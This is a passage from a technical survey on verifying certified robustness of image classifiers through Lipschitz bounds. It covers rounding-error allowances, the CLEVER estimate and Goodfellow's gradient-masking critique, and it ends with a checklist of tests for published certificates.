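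The method bounds the rounding error by tracking it through the layers. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it processes. The method also checks that no number becomes too large to store. An evaluator can tighten the bounds by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring part of the deviation. The table gives certified accuracy for the same three networks.

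| Certifier | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo's own code | 95.41% | 79.57% | 36.17% |
| Tobler and colleagues, exact arithmetic | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Murray, allowing for rounding | 95.17% | 78.47% | 16.96% |
| Murray, with 64-bit measurements | 95.31% | 79.08% | 27.52% |

The rounding allowance lowered certified accuracy substantially on CIFAR-10 because the allowance grows with the norm of the input, which averages about 207 times ε. For a handwriting network with the same architecture, the ratio of input norm to ε is 35, and certified accuracy fell by less than one point.

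The new check rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual budgets. Its version of Gram iteration runs in 64-bit arithmetic, bounds its own rounding error, and cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from hours to about 20 seconds. A computer has checked the proofs of the theorems, but the Python program that applies them is not formally verified.

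The check certified nothing for networks running in 16-bit arithmetic. This matters for large Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format. If such a network also runs in 16-bit arithmetic after training, its published certificates need a separate argument about rounding errors.

### Estimating the constant from sampled gradients

A certificate can also fail because its Lipschitz constant is only an estimate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates the distance around an image within which no error exists. It samples batches of random points in a ball around the image (500 batches of 1,024 points in the original experiments) and measures the gradient of the gap between two classes' logits at each point. It then fits a probability distribution with a finite upper limit to the largest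 gradient norm from each batch, and uses that limit as the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the gap between the two logits at the image divided by this constant, capped at the radius of the ball.

The distribution fitted the samples well, but a good fit does not prove that the estimated constant is high enough. On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the ℓ2 distances at which Carlini and Wagner's attack found errors. The score was larger than the attack's distance on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and on at most 4% for two other networks. These larger scores would be false as certificates, because the attack found errors at smaller distances. Weng and colleagues say the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small, which makes CLEVER more defensible as a rough measure of robustness.

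Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step that rounds each pixel to a multiple of 1/255. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it a high score.

CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function is not Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose a network has one input and the ramps together cover a billionth of its range. The rounding step then has a Lipschitz constant of a billion, but the chance that any of 512,000 random samples lands on a ramp is only about 0.05%.

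The flat steps also stall FGSM and PGD. A gradient-based attack would therefore fail while CLEVER gave a high score, and the two results would seem to confirm each other even though both are wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is for evaluators who know how the network works and can therefore ignore the rounding step when computing gradients. When they did this for an ImageNet network with two kinds of image compression, the CLEVER scores did not rise. For the runner-up class, the mean score was 0.142 without compression, and 0.102 and 0.115 with the two kinds of compression.

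This reply addresses only masking that the evaluator knows about and can work around. CLEVER remains an estimate because its samples can still miss steep regions.

### Tests for a published certificate

Attacks can expose a false certificate, but its validity has to come from how the evaluator computed the constant and the margin. A published certificate should therefore pass both kinds of test:

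1. **An upper bound on the constant.** Compute it from the finished weights with an exact layer formula or Gram iteration, using the network's actual padding. Then search for the input where the logits change fastest. If they change faster than the claimed L anywhere, the constant is wrong, even if no prediction changes.
2. **Unchanged radii after rescaling.** Multiply all the logits by a constant, or halve one ReLU layer's weights and biases and double the next layer's weights. The recomputed radii should not grow. This test would have exposed GloRo's power-iteration flaw.
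3. **Correct answers on known cases.** The certifier should report a radius of zero when the top two logits are equal, and no more than the exact distance for a linear classifier.
4. **Attacks at each image's own certified radius.** A fixed budget tests large radii too gently. Use gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, include inputs close to the decision boundary, and measure the length of each perturbation with its rounding error included.
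5. **An allowance for rounding.** State the number format in which the network runs, and require a margin large enough to cover rounding in both the network and the certifier.
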